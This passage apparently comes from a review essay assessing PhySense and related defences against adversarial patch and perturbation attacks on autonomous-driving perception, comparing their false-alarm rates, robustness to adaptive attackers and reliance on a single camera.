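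Real attacks are probably much rarer than one object in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be genuine. PercepGuard and VOGUES also raise too many false alarms, roughly 500 and 330 per 10,000 objects.

Yu and colleagues reply that most of PhySense's errors confuse cars with trucks, which are often similar in size and behaviour. A self-driving car would usually treat the two alike, so these errors may do little harm. A designer could also suppress alarms when the two labels call for the same action. But the published rates do not show how many false alarms would remain. Misclassifying a car as a pedestrian could also cause the sudden braking an attacker wants.

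False-alarm rates can also vary greatly between tests. When Yu and colleagues ran PercepGuard on their own data, it detected 95.9% of attacks but had a false-alarm rate of 23.3%, compared with 5% in its designers' main test. They attribute the higher rate partly to training, in which PercepGuard learned to associate rectangles distorted by the attacks with vehicles. The comparison may therefore reflect that training data as much as the method of checking motion alone.

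Yu and colleagues also compared PhySense with two methods that try to remove the perturbation from the picture. Jujutsu led to the correct label for 11.4% of attacked objects and DiffPure for 25.3%. The researchers attribute DiffPure's failures mainly to its training on pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, whereas the detector used 416 × 416. A version trained at the detector's size might have done better.

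### Attackers who know about PhySense

An adaptive attacker has to make the detector and PhySense give the same wrong label, and keep doing so as the object moves. Yu and colleagues tested three strategies and measured the share of adversarial examples that got past PhySense at least once. The share was 12% for attempts to mislead the analysis of texture and behaviour, 7% for attacks that used the final answers of both systems as feedback, and 0% for attempts to exploit the labels carried over from earlier frames. In physical tests, such attacks rarely succeeded.

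These results are encouraging but don't settle how robust PhySense is. Parts of the system have no usable gradient, so Yu and colleagues searched for attacks with a genetic algorithm, which tries many candidates, keeps the best and varies them. The second strategy takes account of every kind of evidence, and they expected it to be stronger than the first, but it did worse. They attribute this to the time needed to evaluate each candidate. The search for the third strategy often got stuck. Both failures may reflect the limits of the search more than the strength of the defence, and Yu and colleagues accept that an attacker with more time and computing power could do better.

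Search without a gradient can produce strong attacks. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary search to find light patterns that disrupted a network's estimates of distance. They tested the candidate patterns with real equipment, and parts of objects disappeared from the estimated scene.

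A later defence makes part of this problem easier to study. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) criticises earlier systems, including PhySense, for processing appearance and motion separately and comparing them only at the end. Its network uses motion to adjust how it represents appearance, but not the other way round. It then produces one set of class probabilities from appearance, V, and another from motion, M. It measures their disagreement with

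D = Σ M ln(M/V) + Σ V ln(V/M),

where each sum runs over the classes. Suppose appearance gives 90% to "pedestrian" and 10% to "car", while motion gives the reverse. Then D is about 3.5. If motion instead gave 80% to "pedestrian" and 20% to "car", D would be only 0.08. When D exceeds a threshold, the system uses the label that motion suggests.

This measure has a gradient, so an attacker can optimise against it directly. On nuScenes, the defence corrected 92.1% of attacked objects, compared with 86.5% before. Under adaptive attack, it corrected 72.4%. These figures are lower than PhySense's, but the attacks and test conditions differ, so they don't show that the newer system is weaker.

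It also treats small jumps in an object's track as evidence of an attack. In Yu and colleagues' tests, such jumps misled PercepGuard, because a cyclist whose rectangle vanished for a few frames seemed to move as fast as a car.

### Size and texture instead of shape

Yu and colleagues say PhySense imitates how people recognise things, and cite Biederman's theory of recognition by components as a guide to its features. But PhySense does not represent an object's parts or how they join. It uses size and texture. It leaves out detailed geometry because extracting this from camera images takes too much computing time, and colour because it varies too much within a class.

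People seem to do nearly the opposite. They rely heavily on shape and can usually do without texture, and the evidence that they use real-world size is weak. The proportions of a three-dimensional box do give some information about shape, enough to tell a bus from a pedestrian but not from a lorry of the same size.

The interactions in PhySense are the ways road users respond to one another over time. They also differ from the relations Biederman and colleagues studied in scenes, such as support, position and size. So we can learn little from PhySense's success or failure about whether scene relations protect people from adversarial images.

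Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) also cite human drivers in support of their defence, *PhyScout*, which they base on the observation that people quickly notice when an obstacle jumps or vanishes. The system picks out stable points in successive frames, predicts where they should appear next, and looks for large errors. It can do this in under 100 milliseconds without a graphics processor. This ability differs from recognising an object by its attributes, because people can notice that something has jumped without knowing what it is.

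### One camera behind all the evidence

Size, behaviour and interactions all depend on the three-dimensional boxes, and texture comes from the same camera. An attack that made the network produce wrong boxes could therefore corrupt three of the four kinds of evidence at once. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on the sensors could make PhySense's physical measurements inaccurate.

Networks that estimate distance from a single camera are vulnerable to attack. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes earlier work in which printed patches on vehicles caused average errors of more than 6 metres in real driving video, and textures covering a vehicle caused errors of more than 10 metres. It also mentions a patch that affected both distance estimates and three-dimensional object detection. None of these results concerns the network in PhySense.

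Suppose a car 4.5 metres long is 20 metres away, but a network places it at 26 metres. If the network works out size from distance, the car will seem 30% larger, or 5.85 metres long. The network could then mistake it for a truck, but hardly for a pedestrian. If the error changed from frame to frame, it would also distort the car's estimated speed and interactions.

Several later defences check for consistency between separate networks or cameras. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the rectangles from an object detector with the outlines from a separate network that marks each object's pixels. An attack on one network may not affect the other, but both use the same picture. *AD²* (2026) uses cameras with overlapping views and trains a classifier to detect inconsistencies between the cameras or with earlier frames. A patch on an object would appear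 consistently in every camera that can see it, so this approach seems better suited to attacks on individual cameras.

A separate kind of sensor gives more independent evidence. Yu and colleagues tried PhySense with lidar, but its accuracy was only 85.6% because the lidar system sometimes failed to detect objects even without an attack. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) applies the idea to uncrewed boats, comparing the camera's label with motion measured by an independent sensor. An attacker would have to change how the boat moves to make the two agree.

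In those tests, however, patches on the hull made the detector miss boats altogether, but never changed their labels. PhySense cannot counter such an attack because it builds boxes only for objects that the detector has found, so if the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no label to check.
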